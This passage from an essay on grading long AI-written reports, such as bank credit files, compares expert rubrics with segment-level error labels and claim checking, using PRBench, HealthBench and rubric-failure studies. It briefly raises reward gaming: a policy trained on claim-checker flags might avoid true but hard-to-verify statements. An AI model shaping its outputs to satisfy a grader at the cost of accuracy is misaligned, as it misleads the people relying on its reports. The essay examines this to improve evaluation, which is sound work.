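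The total might still be affordable. Wu and colleagues trained their factual reward model on 5,011 sentences, about as many as eight or nine credit files contain. Labelling those files would take about 180 hours and cost $27,000, but the training data would cover only eight or nine borrowers. Labelling five pages from each of 67 files would give the same number of sentences and far more variety. Analysts would also have to read the other 35 pages of each file to catch contradictions like the one between pages 6 and 31, which would add about 63 hours at 250 words a minute.

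An AI labeller can reduce reviewers' work by selecting which answers they check. Enguehard and colleagues estimate that letting lawyers skip the answers their grader rated highly would save up to 50% of review time on their own contracts and 30% on public ones, but nobody would see the errors the grader missed in the skipped answers.

Computing time also matters during training. Corbière and colleagues report that their grader takes 4 seconds per body CT report on two consumer graphics cards, even when it processes 32 reports at once. Grading 512 outputs for one training step would take 34 minutes at that speed, and a credit file is many times longer than a CT report.

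### The case for rubrics

A rubric avoids many of these problems because its writer decides in advance what matters. For the credit file, the item with the highest weight could be "concludes that the borrower breaches its covenant". The grader would then fail the wrong conclusion on page 40, however many correct sentences came before it. Another item could require the file to disclose the breach on the first page, which error labels for single sentences don't cover.

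*PRBench* (Professional Reasoning Bench; Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to finance and law. It contains 1,100 questions from Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Finance and legal professionals wrote the questions and 10 to 30 criteria for each. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant tax rule. The finance categories include accuracy, risk disclosure and whether a reader can follow the working.

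Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. For 101 questions, two experts and several AI models then judged whether answers met each criterion.

| Grader | Average kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.589 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

Two of the three AI graders agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other. This is probably because an expert has already done the hardest part, which is deciding what a correct answer should say. A grader can then check whether an answer says the borrower is in breach, for example, without working out whether that is true.

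HealthBench uses a similar method for 5,000 medical conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total. Akyürek and colleagues report higher agreement, measured by F1, than HealthBench's developers did. OpenAI's GDPval covers work from many occupations and instead has professionals compare a model's finished work with a human expert's.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025) extends rubrics to long research reports, using more than 2,500 criteria written by experts. The best systems met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed context implied by the request or reasoned poorly about what they found. These faults often involve the whole report, so segment labels would probably miss many of them.

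Rubrics also take a long time to write. *ResearchRubrics* took over 2,800 hours, or about 1.1 hours per criterion, though that includes writing the prompts. At that rate, a rubric with 16 items, the median for finance in PRBench, would take about 18 hours. That is close to the time needed to label one credit file, but the bank could reuse the rubric for every draft about the same borrower.

### What rubrics miss

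A rubric catches only the errors its writer anticipated. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors rubrics miss. They had a model insert one error into each of a set of medical answers written by OpenAI's o3 model, then graded the original and altered versions with the same rubric. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs and judged about 80% of the errors serious enough to change a diagnosis or treatment.

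The measure is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = share of wins + ½ × share of ties

A perfect rubric scores 1, and one that doesn't distinguish the original from the other version scores 0.5. HealthBench's rubrics scored 0.599. A score of about 0.6 could mean that the original wins 30% of comparisons, ties 60% and loses 10%. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of HealthBench's 11, scored close to chance. Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks in the study.

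The original won most of its comparisons for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the hardest errors for the rubrics to catch, although clinicians agreed strongly that they matter. Wrong figures in a credit file are a similar kind of error, and a rubric with 16 items can't list every figure in 600 sentences.

More specific criteria help. In a separate test with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, the best rubrics listed particular facts for the grader to check. When Farrow and colleagues removed those criteria, the score on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. However, the model that wrote those rubrics had an unusual advantage: access to information about the correct answer.

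The table applies these findings to the credit file.

| Problem | Rubric | Segment labels |
|---|---|---|
| Missing maturity date | Caught if listed | No segment to label |
| False verdict on page 40 | Caught, with a high weight | Caught, but needs a severity weight |
| Wrong tax figure on page 22 | Missed unless listed | Caught if the grader has the tax return |
| $28m on page 6, $18m on page 31 | Caught if an item covers net debt | Caught if the grader compares the pages |
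| Breach first mentioned on page 38 | Caught if listed | Missed |

### Using both

Farrow and colleagues tried the most direct combination, checking individual claims when the rubric finds no difference. They took 380 pairs of answers that the rubric had scored equally, split the answers into claims and searched for evidence on each one. The planted error appeared among the claims 88.7% of the time, and the checker flagged it in 87.5% of those cases, so claim checking caught about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed.

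The checker also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flagged claims may have been false. But if many were true, a policy trained on these flags would learn to avoid true statements that are hard to find evidence for. A bank might get fewer false alarms by checking claims against the borrower's own documents instead of the web.

One test used in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains AI research systems with rubrics, combines a rubric score with separate measures of answer and citation accuracy. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another test, ResearchQA, whose rubrics include checks on citations. RadMatch also combines rubric-style scoring with error detection. It uses the radiologist's findings like a rubric for that patient and counts any unsupported finding in the AI-written report as a located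 error. However, it needs a finished reference report, which a bank doesn't have for a new borrower.

These results don't show how a policy would learn from both signals in a long document. A rubric score is applied at the last token, on page 40, but the mistake that caused the false verdict is on page 31, about 5,000 tokens earlier, so it would be hard to penalize that mistake specifically during training. A segment label on page 31 would apply the penalty to the right passage, provided the grader had also read page 6.
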